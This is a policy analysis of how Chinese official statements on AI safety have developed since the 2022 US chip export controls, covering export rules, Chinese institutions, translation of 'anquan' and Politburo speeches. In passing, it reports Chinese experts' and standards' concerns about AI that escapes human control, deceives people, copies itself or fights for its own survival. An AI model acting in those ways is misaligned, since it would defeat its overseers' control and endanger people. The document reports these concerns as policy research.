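# Chinese official language on AI safety since the 2022 US chip export controls

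## What are the US chip controls, and who speaks for China on AI safety?

On 7 October 2022 the United States began to restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. Since then, Chinese leaders, diplomats and regulators have issued many speeches, declarations and rules about the dangers of AI. The controls may have made the Chinese government more careful about AI, or more defensive. Testing either explanation requires knowing what the United States restricted and when, which Chinese texts are authoritative, and what the Chinese word for "safety" covers.

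### The rule of October 2022

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which specialised chips, above all those of the American company Nvidia, do far faster than ordinary processors. The US government controls exports of these chips through licences. Sellers apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, which approves or refuses each application.

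BIS announced the first rule in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rule required a licence to sell China advanced chips, computers that contain them, or anything bound for a Chinese supercomputer. It also covered chipmaking equipment and supplies to any factory in China that produced processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less, or flash storage of 128 layers or more. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories of that kind faced a "presumption of denial", meaning BIS refuses unless the applicant gives it strong reason not to. BIS said it would decide case by case for factories owned by multinationals. Americans also needed a licence to help any of these factories with their work. The rule took effect in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October.

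US officials gave military and political reasons for the controls. BIS argued that China was using these chips to build advanced weapons, speed up its military planning and commit human rights abuses, and one official added that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The reasons did not include accidents or loss of control (AI systems that act against human intentions and that people can no longer stop). The US government was not asking China to be more careful with AI, so any effect of the controls on Chinese talk about safety would be a by-product.

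### How the controls changed

BIS widened the rule a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, the licence requirement has depended on where a company is headquartered as well as where the chips go, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in another country also needs a licence. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes this change in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), where "D:5" is the official label for a group of countries under US arms embargo, including China. In December 2024, BIS added further controls on supercomputers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing items in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

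The Biden administration's last and broadest step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, controlled the weights of closed AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) sets out the terms. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

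US policy then changed direction several times. In April 2025 Washington began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold to China. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), this left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. Washington relented on the H20 later that year, but in November the White House refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its newer Blackwell design (The Decoder, *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*). In December President Trump announced that China could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, with a 25% charge on each one. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* attributes this reversal to concern in Washington that banning sales outright was speeding up China's own chip industry.

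The H200 decision became law on 15 January 2026 with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power, below 21,000. Under the rule, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what its maker had shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test every shipment first.

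By May 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to a Reuters report cited in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The Fudan paper attributes this partly to American licensing conditions and partly to Chinese caution about tampering and dependence. Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to late October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports. The loosening could therefore be dated to December, January or the chips' arrival, and the choice affects which Chinese statements count as responses to it.

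The day before Nvidia's announcement, BIS had restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent American chips in foreign data centres, which lets them use the chips without importing them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is about 570 chips at the January ceiling. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

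The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms of which they own at least half. BIS suspended the rule within weeks as part of a trade truce, in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that BIS has since prolonged the suspension.

| Date | Change | Direction | Source |
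|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Start | BIS |
| 25 October 2023, in force 17 November | Wider chip rule; licences also for Chinese firms' units abroad | Tightening | BIS; Crowell & Moring |
| 2 December 2024, published 5 December | New controls on chipmaking equipment, supercomputers and advanced computing items | Tightening | BIS |
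| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licences, control of model weights | Tightening | Hogan Lovells |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tightening | Jin and colleagues |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule | Loosening | The Legal 500 |
| Later in 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Loosening | Tom's Hardware |
| 30 September 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Tightening | BIS |
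| 10 November 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended, now until 10 January 2027 | Loosening | BIS; DIGITIMES |
| December 2025 | Trump announces H200 sales | Loosening | Tom's Hardware |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips | Loosening | BIS |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance: the 2023 licence rule for Chinese units abroad still applies | Tightening in effect | Crowell & Moring |
| 16 November 2026, in force 19 November | Licences for chips that Chinese firms use remotely; Diffusion Rule formally rescinded | Tightening | The National Law Review |

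Until January 2025, every major step tightened the controls. Since then, the US has switched between loosening and tightening them several times, which makes it easier to test whether official Chinese language on AI safety changes with US policy.

### Who speaks for China

"China says" is a risky way to begin a sentence about AI. Official texts come from the Communist Party, from the state that it leads and from a ring of advisory bodies, and they differ greatly in authority. Matt Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traced how an idea passes between these layers. Roughly, from the top down:

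| Level | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, Party leader and president | 2018 speech asking for AI that is safe (or secure), reliable and controllable | Sets the direction for everyone below |
| The Party's Central Committee | Decision of the Third Plenum, its meeting of July 2024 | Tells officials what to work on |
| National People's Congress (laws) and State Council, the cabinet (plans and regulations) | Personal Information Protection Law, 2021; national AI plan, 2017 | Laws bind everyone; plans steer money and effort |
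| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet and AI regulator, and the ministries | Rules on recommendation algorithms, 2021 | Bind companies |
| Standards and expert committees, such as TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that the CAC guides | TC260's AI safety frameworks | Mostly guidance |
| State think tanks and university centres | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Advice only |

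Diplomats are somewhat outside this hierarchy. They speak for the state, but to foreigners, and their texts show what China wants other governments to hear.

In September 2021, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued a set of ethical norms, one of which was that humans should always keep control of AI. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, treats the norms as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily show what the Party leadership thought. Two years later, Xi put nearly the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles for the world, which gave them the leadership's backing. The idea was therefore in circulation before the chip controls existed, but an analyst who quoted the 2021 text as "China's position" would have been two years early.

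The Party leadership also gives orders to regulators. In December 2020 the Central Committee issued the first Party document with a specific call for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC published draft rules on the algorithms in August 2021 and final rules on December 31. Draft rules need to be read with caution because they can change before they are final. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring companies to guarantee that chatbot output was "true and accurate", a standard that no language model could meet. The final version was, in Sheehan's words, "significantly less restrictive".

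China's government can be working on AI policy even when its top leaders say little about it. Sheehan found that, as of mid-2023, Xi had rarely spoken about specific questions of AI regulation, and the rules showed no sign of his personal involvement. Ministries and scholars had done most of the work on them, each with their own interests. The CAC exists to control online content, so its early AI rules are mostly about content and don't show the full range of China's concerns about AI.

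Sources with the least official authority speak more freely, but their statements are weaker evidence of the government's position. The Fudan analysts wrote in May 2026 that China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of chip sales in place of fair market access. They also quoted the Foreign Ministry's comment on the same summit, which said that two major AI powers need to work together on the technology's development and governance. Both statements come from Chinese state institutions, but only the ministry's commits the government to anything.

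### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety, the prevention of accidents and harm, or security, protection against enemies and threats to the state. Translators have to choose between them, and their choice can make a sentence about censorship appear to be about AI escaping human control.

The CAC's 2021 rules require certain companies to complete an "algorithm *anquan* self-assessment". Here *anquan* is better translated as "security" than "safety". The rules apply to algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, and Sheehan explains that the assessment was meant to stop politically sensitive content and content that infringed citizens' economic or social rights. In English, "safety assessment" sounds like a test of whether the system might malfunction.

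The other sense concerns what might go wrong with the model itself. It appears in an article published in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, in the weeks after the Third Plenum. The writer asked for research on "frontier safety technology" and for technology to ensure the *anquan* and controllability of general-purpose large models.

Many sentences fall between these two. Sheehan reads senior leaders' use of Xi's 2018 formula, in context, as mainly about national security and about China controlling the technology itself rather than depending on foreigners, although the wording seems to ask for safe and controllable machines. The neighbouring words and the sentence's place in its document usually show which meaning is intended, so a raw count of *anquan* in official texts measures very little until someone has sorted the uses.

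### Three questions that get merged

Comparing texts of the same rank can show whether the language changed, for example Xi's speeches with his earlier speeches, or standards with earlier standards. If a think tank's warning from 2022 is compared with a Party decision from 2024, any difference may reflect only the rank of the two sources.

Texts alone cannot show whether Chinese officials mean what they say. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a British summit in November 2023. Real alarm could explain the signature, but so could a wish not to be shut out of international rule-making, a fear Chinese officials had voiced repeatedly. The declaration also placed no new requirements on its signatories. Sheehan left the question open. More demanding steps, such as creating a safety institute with real powers or a binding test for models, would be better evidence of concern than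 another signature.

Even if Chinese official language on AI safety changed after October 2022, the chip controls may not have caused the change. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 54 days after the first chip rule, and set off a worldwide argument about AI risk. Almost everything Chinese officials said from 2023 onwards came after both events, so timing alone cannot separate their effects. A comparison group helps with this problem. To study whether US restrictions pushed Chinese programmers towards open AI models, Jin and colleagues compared them with American programmers around major US policy events. Weekly copying of the relevant code projects rose by 0.143 copies per project among Chinese programmers and 0.012 among American programmers. Even with this comparison, they claim an association, not a proven effect. Government statements have no similarly convenient comparison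 group.

*Reactivity* is the degree to which Chinese official language or conduct on AI safety changes because of US actions. Retaliation in trade is a separate matter. In December 2024, China responded to the chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026), but a government can retaliate this way without changing its position on AI risk.

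In 1976, the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two opposing international relations models of how pressure affects a rival. In the *spiral model*, the rival is fearful, so it sees pressure as aggression and gives a harder response. Both sides then feel less secure, and reassurance would have served them better. In the *deterrence model*, the rival is ambitious and pressure restrains it, while concessions look like weakness and encourage it to push further.

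The two models lead to different expectations about a step such as the H200 permission, which should calm China if it is fearful but embolden it if it is ambitious. Both are based on the assumption that American policy drives Beijing's behavior. If Chinese officials talk about AI safety mainly because AI systems have become more capable, or because Chinese scientists keep warning them, then reactivity to American policy is low and neither model explains much of what they say.

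## How can attention to AI safety be measured, and where did it stand in October 2022?

Researchers can't observe a government's attention directly, so they have to infer it from how its documents treat a subject. Some kinds of treatment commit the author to more than others. Five features of a text are worth checking.

One measure of attention to AI safety is the author's rank in the hierarchy of Party, state and advisory bodies. Another is where safety appears in the document. A subject with its own heading near the goals probably worries the author more than one in a subordinate clause at the end. Placement also helps to show which danger the author has in mind. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes how the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, tests AI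 models on hazardous chemicals. CAICT filed this testing under "content security", beside gambling and pornography, which suggests that it was not mainly checking for weapons risk.

*Specificity* is how precisely a text names the risks. If it warns about models that copy themselves, engineers can test for that, whereas "ensure that AI is safe" could mean almost anything. *Duties* are instructions to a particular body, ideally with a date. Legal *force* depends on whether anyone faces a penalty for ignoring the text.

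A document can be strong on one of these features and weak on another. Party decisions rank highest but tend to be vague, while technical standards rank much lower but can be very exact. Adding the five features into a single score would hide these differences. For example, a rule on deepfakes can be binding without being evidence that its drafters feared losing control of AI.

### Why a word count misleads

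The national AI plan that the State Council issued in July 2017 shows why a raw count of *anquan* is a poor measure of attention to AI safety. Its section on supervising AI uses the word eight times, including once in the heading. Two of those uses are part of the term for cybersecurity, and one is part of "national security". The other five could mean protection from accidents, from enemies or from both.

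Translators have disagreed about these five. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of China specialists, uses "security" or "secure" throughout the section. Wei Dai, commenting on fortyeridania's post *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) on the forum LessWrong, objected that the translators had always chosen "security" instead of working out the sense from the context. In Wei Dai's version, the State Council calls for an "AI safety supervision and evaluation system", which sounds like a different policy.

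Chinese institutions also use *anquan* very broadly. The think tank CAICT, in its white paper on AI *anquan* (translated by DigiChina), sorts the risks into cybersecurity, data security, algorithmic security and information security. A model that makes bad decisions would fit under algorithmic security, but loss of control has no category of its own.

### Three studies of the texts

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to get past simple counting by measuring which words occur near each other. They gathered official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025, and had a program slide a window of 15 words along each one. They scored each pair of terms by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

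NPMI(x, y) = log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ] / (−log p(x, y))

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The score is 0 if two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together. Guo and Zhang then linked associated terms into a network for each jurisdiction and calculated each term's *degree centrality*, roughly the share of other terms it is linked to.

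| Texts | Most connected term (degree centrality) | Closest neighbours of "safety" or *anquan* (NPMI) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | high risk (0.367) | health (0.517), security (0.319) |
| United States | risk (0.388) | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) |
| China | *anquan* (0.286) | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226), rights and interests (0.225) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the Chinese texts merge technical safety with national security, and that *anquan* in practice means keeping social order. Their method guarantees part of that result, because it maps words and Chinese uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security". The program will draw a single point for *anquan* whatever the writers meant, whereas the European and American networks can have separate points for the two English words.

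The claim about social order also depends on very few words. One occurrence of a word can fall inside up to 15 successive windows, so "stability", which appears in 135 windows, may occur only about nine times in the Chinese collection. *Anquan* appears in 128 of those 135 windows, but nine mentions of "stability" are too few to establish the meaning of a word that appears in 2,294 windows. The American finding is weaker still, because "robustness" appears in 15 windows, which a single occurrence could produce. The procedural words near *anquan* are more informative. They include "evaluation", "grading" and "filing" (registration with the authorities), which suggests that *anquan* in these texts is often something a company must demonstrate to a regulator.

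Siddiqui and colleagues used human readers instead. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and coded them line by line in the original languages, which gave 241 Chinese quotations and 189 American ones. They adapted their categories from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. Two authors independently graded how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion. They did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between coders, and another team might have graded some topics differently.

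The researchers found strong overlap on transparency and reliability, moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, and weak overlap on privacy. Chinese documents mentioned chemical and biological risks, but less often than American ones did. The researchers also found "some evidence" of Chinese concern about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human oversight, but judged that Americans discussed these dangers far more widely.

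The results from Siddiqui and colleagues describe Chinese AI governance broadly, and official language only in part. Companies wrote 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations, while Party and state bodies wrote only 82. Including companies made sense because they help write standards and show how rules work in practice.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects statements that acknowledge extreme risks or threats to safety and security. Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for terms such as "artificial general intelligence" (AI that can match people across most mental tasks), "existential risk" and "alignment" (making AI pursue what people intend), and did not claim to be systematic. Their Chinese section on safety contains seven quotations, four from academics and three from a single TC260 document. Two of those three are about illegal or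 politically forbidden content, so only one official passage is about extreme risk. It tells companies to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The study shows that some prominent Chinese experts hold these worries, but not how common the worries are, because Wasil and Durgin did not set out to collect statements from people who dismiss them.

None of this work can show whether attention rose or fell. Guo and Zhang merged three years of texts into one network, described their data as a snapshot, and recommended a study over a longer period. Siddiqui and colleagues compared countries rather than years, and took most of their documents from 2023 or later. Wasil and Durgin's quotations date from 2020 to 2024, but a handful of passages chosen for their content cannot establish a trend. A comparison with the period before October 2022 has to start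 from the individual documents.

### The official record before the controls

| Document | Rank | Place of safety | Risks named | Duties and dates | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, July 2017 | State Council | A warning near the start; one of six supporting measures near the end | Jobs, social ethics, privacy, "robot alienation" | Ability to assess and control AI *anquan* by 2025 | Directs officials |
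| Governance principles, June 2019 | Expert committee under the science ministry | Fifth of eight principles | Tampering, opacity, unnamed risks from more advanced AI | General appeals, no dates | None |
| Ethical Norms, September 2021 | The same committee | Part of the fourth of six basic norms | Loss of human control, without detail | General requirements, no dates | No penalties |
| Recommendation algorithm rules, December 2021 | CAC | Central, in the sense of content security | Politically sensitive content, harm to citizens' rights | Self-assessments, disclosure to users | Binds companies |
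| Deepfake rules, November 2022 | CAC | Central, in the same sense | Harmful or deceptive content | Evaluations by providers | Binds companies |

The 2017 plan is mainly a programme for catching up in AI and then leading. The State Council wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and most of the plan covers research, industry and defence. But in the opening section, the State Council also asks officials to take "potential safety risks" seriously and to keep AI development "safe, reliable, and controllable". Xi Jinping used almost the same phrase in October 2018 at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group. Lower bodies then repeated what he had said, and the preface to CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) mentions the session.

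The plan is weaker on specificity. In the section on supervision, the State Council told officials to focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term, with catastrophe the focus in neither period. The plan comes closest to mentioning catastrophe when it calls for international research on "robot alienation". The Chinese word for alienation, *yihua* (异化), literally suggests becoming different or abnormal, and it is also the usual term for Marx's theory of alienation. Wei Dai guessed that the drafters meant robots with values alien to human ones. Another commenter relayed a suggestion that it meant people losing their jobs to robots. Because the phrase can be read either way, it is weak evidence that the drafters were concerned about runaway machines.

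The plan is more specific about dates, calling for China to have its first AI laws and regulations, and the ability to assess and control AI *anquan*, by 2025. Chinese officials had therefore been told, five years before the chip controls, to produce AI rules between roughly 2022 and 2025. Any estimate of how much the controls or ChatGPT contributed to the rules of that period has to allow for those that were coming anyway.

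An archive's label can obscure the rank of a document's author, as it does for the 2019 principles. New America's *Translation* (2019) attributes them to an expert committee that the Ministry of Science and Technology had set up. The AGORA archive's entry, *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists them as "enacted by the Chinese central government", although it also calls them "aspirational". An analyst who sorted documents by the "enacted" label would rank a committee's advice equally with a State Council plan.

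In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the committee's fifth principle, "secure/safe and controllable", is largely about engineering. The committee wanted systems that people can explain and audit and that resist tampering. In the last principle, it called for continued research into "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". This shows some worry about where the technology was heading three years before the controls, but the committee named no particular risk and assigned nobody to study such risks.

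Two years later the same committee published *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). Article 3 contains the sentence that matters most for this history, an instruction to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan calls this the first hint that specific concerns about frontier AI safety were entering Chinese policy discussion. The sentence before it gives people the right to refuse AI services, to withdraw from dealing with an AI and to terminate a system's operations at any time. The committee may therefore have been thinking partly of customers stuck with an automated service, and partly of machines that nobody can switch off. It didn't explain, and elsewhere in the norms it warned readers not to "underestimate or exaggerate" ethical risks. Xi reused the phrase in 2023 without making it more specific.

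The CAC's first rules, unlike the committee's texts, had legal force, but they addressed concerns other than AI safety. Sheehan, interviewed by Colville (2024) for *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, said that the regulators had worked backwards from problems as they saw them. They thought recommendation algorithms threatened the Party's ability to decide what was news, and that deepfakes threatened social stability. Sheehan said the science ministry was the only part of the government that referred to AI safety before ChatGPT.

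The deepfake rules came out after the first chip controls but otherwise belong to the period before them. The Central Committee had asked for measures on deepfakes in December 2020, and the rules continued the CAC's existing work on online content. The CAC released them in late November 2022, seven weeks after the controls and five days before ChatGPT appeared, so sorting documents by date could easily make them look like a response to Washington.

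Chinese diplomats had also begun to warn other governments about AI in war. On 13 December 2021, the disarmament ambassador Li Song submitted a Chinese position paper on military AI, with proposals for keeping international stability, to a United Nations weapons conference. This is recorded in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (Zhu, 2021), a Tsinghua University report on the militarisation of AI and how China and the United States might cooperate on it. China was therefore presenting itself abroad as a contributor to rules on dangerous AI ten months before the controls, at least on weapons.

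### What scientists were writing

Chinese researchers gave much blunter warnings. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) described three sources of danger: models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. They proposed assessing such a system by its abilities, motives and behaviour. During research, they wanted developers to make models interpretable and strictly limit the values built into them. Once systems were in use, developers should select their motives and give them human values. They also warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which a system improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities. They wrote that without adequate countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

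Gao Wen, the last of the paper's seven authors, was a dean at Peking University and director of a major AI laboratory, and he sat on several of the government's science advisory bodies. He had also led the Politburo's 2018 study session on AI, so China's leaders had access to someone who took catastrophic risk seriously. But the paper came out in June 2021, more than two years after the session, so it is not evidence that he raised the subject there. Nor does it commit the government to anything. The journal printed it in a series on AI *anquan* and "independent and controllable" development, a phrase for technology that does not leave China dependent on foreigners, so even scientists were discussing runaway AI under the same heading as foreign supply.

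Others shared the concerns of Gao and his co-authors. Wasil and Durgin quote Fang Bingxing, a network security specialist at Guangzhou University, who wrote in 2020 that AI systems defending a "right to survive" could turn on people and bring disaster. Wang (2020), in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk"), argued that ethical constraints and company self-regulation were failing and would not contain the risks of future AI. Wang's subtitle calls AI risk a research field in urgent need of opening up, which suggests that few people in China were working on it. Sheehan similarly told Colville in September 2024 that two years earlier, just before the controls, AI safety came up in private conversation but had no part in mainstream policy discussion and little in mainstream science.

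### Who reads these texts for English speakers

A few organisations produce much of the English-language analysis of this record, for different reasons. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, promotes AI safety and international cooperation on it, so it has a professional interest in finding Chinese concern about safety. Siddiqui and colleagues drew some of their government documents from Concordia's 2023 report. Sheehan works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and has spoken at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He argues that official Chinese uses of "AI safety" have moved closer to Western ones since 2023.

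The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language and published Colville's interview, criticised Sheehan's view by name in 2025. It argued that the Chinese state's idea of AI safety puts the Party's political security first. Its main evidence was a set of official testing standards in which violations of "core socialist values" are listed first among the risks.

This disagreement is mostly about what happened after 2023. The two sides hardly differ on the earlier period, since Sheehan himself describes AI regulation from 2021 to mid-2023 as "a public opinion management issue". Their agreement makes the baseline more reliable, but it still depends on one expert's memory. Sheehan was describing 2022 from 2024, and the contrast with what followed may have led him to underestimate how much attention AI safety received in the earlier years.

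### The baseline

Three phrases that later became prominent were already in official use when the US imposed its chip controls on 7 October 2022. "Safe, reliable, and controllable" and the call for a system to supervise AI *anquan* both date from 2017 at the latest. The Central Committee repeated that call in very similar words at the Third Plenum in 2024. "Always under human control" dates from 2021. The chip controls cannot have produced this wording, but they could have affected who repeated it and how often.

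In October 2022, senior bodies paid little attention to catastrophic risk. The State Council had set a deadline for controlling AI but was concerned mainly with jobs and social ethics. The committee that wrote about human control had no power to enforce it. The CAC had power over companies but was using that power to manage online content. If a senior body named a catastrophic danger after October 2022, that would be evidence of a real change.

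## What have Xi Jinping and the Party leadership said about AI risk since the controls?

On 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo held a regular meeting on the economy. The official summary has one sentence on AI, just after a sentence on electric cars and charging points. It told officials to value the development of general-purpose AI, build a good environment for innovation and "pay attention to preventing risks" (重视防范风险). It didn't name the risks, which could have ranged from wasted investment to politically unwelcome chatbots. The sentence uses "risks" rather than *anquan* (safety or security), so a search for *anquan* would miss it.

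In October 2023 Xi included the line about keeping AI under human control in his Global AI Governance Initiative, which was addressed to other countries. Neither statement gave Chinese officials a specific task, but the Central Committee gave them one in a single clause in July 2024.

### The Third Plenum clause

The Third Plenum's decision, a long blueprint for economic and social policy, includes a clause on AI safety. In the Party's official English version, the clause commits China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan suggests a more direct translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The Chinese text is 建立人工智能安全监管制度, literally "establish artificial intelligence *anquan* supervision system".

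The official translators chose "safety" over "security" and rendered a string of Chinese nouns as a statement of purpose. In their English version, the new systems will *ensure* that AI is safe, whereas the Chinese drafters promised only a system of supervision. "AI security supervision system" would be an equally correct translation, and it could describe a scheme for protecting models from hackers.

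The surrounding text narrows the meaning of the clause, which appears in the decision's national security section under a heading on "public security governance". Here that term concerns large-scale harm to the population. The passage starts with emergency response and disaster relief, then covers food and drug safety, monitoring and early warning for biological dangers, and cybersecurity, with AI directly after that. It uses the same Chinese word, *anquan*, for food, biology, computer networks and AI.

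Sheehan concludes that the Central Committee had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. He is also confident that the clause is not about censorship, because the decision covers AI-generated content in a different section. His conclusion about censorship is better supported than the one about large-scale threats. The clause appears next to cybersecurity, so it could refer to hackers taking over an AI system at least as plausibly as to a model escaping its developers' control. Still, the Central Committee had now listed AI among the possible causes of a public emergency, which neither the 2017 plan nor the CAC's rules on algorithms and deepfakes had done.

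Official commentary in the following weeks did not settle the question, and Sheehan calls the signals mixed. An explainer published with the decision mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but not the dangers of frontier AI. The *People's Daily* article that called for "frontier safety technology" was much closer to what Western researchers mean by AI safety. The explainer probably deserves more weight because it accompanied the decision, while the article was a newspaper opinion piece.

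Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes a December 2024 essay from a research centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the national security authorities. Because of the plenum clause, the centre expected AI safety to be a "key area of work for the next five years". It warned about models that nobody can explain, deepfakes, cyberattacks and scientific innovations that could set off catastrophes. It also listed as a risk that China might develop AI more slowly than other countries. The essay did not explicitly discuss loss of control.

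### Brakes and a grey rhino

On 21 January 2025 Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ding sits on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, and oversees science and technology. He said that safety and development do not conflict, and compared AI to driving on a highway, where nobody dares to accelerate without reliable brakes.

He also called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for a very likely but neglected threat. He said China "will not engage in reckless international competition". According to Concordia AI, senior officials rarely use "gray rhino" for a specific risk, and in finance the label has accompanied concrete government action. Premier Li Qiang had stressed AI safety at Davos a year earlier, but Concordia knows of no earlier official who applied the term to competition over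 AI.

The rhino in Ding's speech stood for a race between countries, which China could blame on another government. He spoke eight days after Washington announced the AI Diffusion Rule. Concordia thinks his comments are consistent with China's criticism of the export controls and also reads them as a sign of heightened concern, and they could well be both. A country with fewer advanced chips than its rival gains from restraint on racing whether or not it fears the technology, so the speech is better evidence of what China wanted from other governments than of Ding's fears about AI.

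The following month's documents were for domestic use. On 25 February China released a revised National Emergency Response Plan, replacing the 2005 version. It lists AI safety among the risks officials must monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo held a study session on building a safer China. Xi again classed AI under public security, along with disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drugs, and cybersecurity, and called for preventing harm in all these fields before it occurs.

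Both texts support Sheehan's reading of the plenum clause, because the leadership kept listing AI alongside the same issues. But they are not fully independent evidence. Chinese officials routinely reuse the wording of recent Party decisions, so the later lists may only be copies of the plenum text. The emergency plan did add a practical task, which was monitoring. The Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of priorities, came out a week later and did not address AI safety.

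### The study session on AI

On 25 April 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. At these sessions, an outside expert gives a lecture and Xi then gives a speech. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture, and the announced subject was strengthening the "development and regulation" (发展和监管) of AI.

Xi spoke mostly about development. According to the official Chinese summary, he told his colleagues to face up to China's weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies. He wanted them to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, and to build a system of AI hardware and software that is "independent and controllable", meaning free of foreign suppliers. He then discussed industry, data, computing infrastructure and government support before turning to risk. That month, Washington began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20.

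Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities for development and unprecedented "risks and challenges". According to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, he called for new AI laws and regulations and for monitoring the technology's risks. His call for monitoring was more specific than anything in the plenum clause, but he described the dangers only vaguely.

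Zhang Xin (张欣), in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to Keep a Firm Hold on the Initiative in AI Governance"), started from Xi's sentence and listed the risks Xi had left out: biased algorithms, misuse of data, loss of privacy, deepfakes, job losses, ethical failures and "even" technology out of control. Zhang also said that certain Western countries were increasing the safety risks by blockading technology. By this argument, the American chip controls themselves make AI more dangerous. The commentary shows only what a writer on a state-run site could say, but a minister later made the same argument in an essay.

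DigiChina's *Forum* on the session points out that the public knows it mainly through a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Xi may have said more about risk than that summary suggests. This matters when comparing his remarks there with his later speeches on AI, because some of those are available in full, and a full text has more room for specific dangers.

In November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on governing the internet. CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) finds that Xi still worried about the Party's control over online discussion but seemed to view AI more as a way to keep that control than as a threat to it. Regulators' first concern about generative AI had been that it would produce content the Party could not manage, but by late 2025 Xi apparently thought the Party could manage it.

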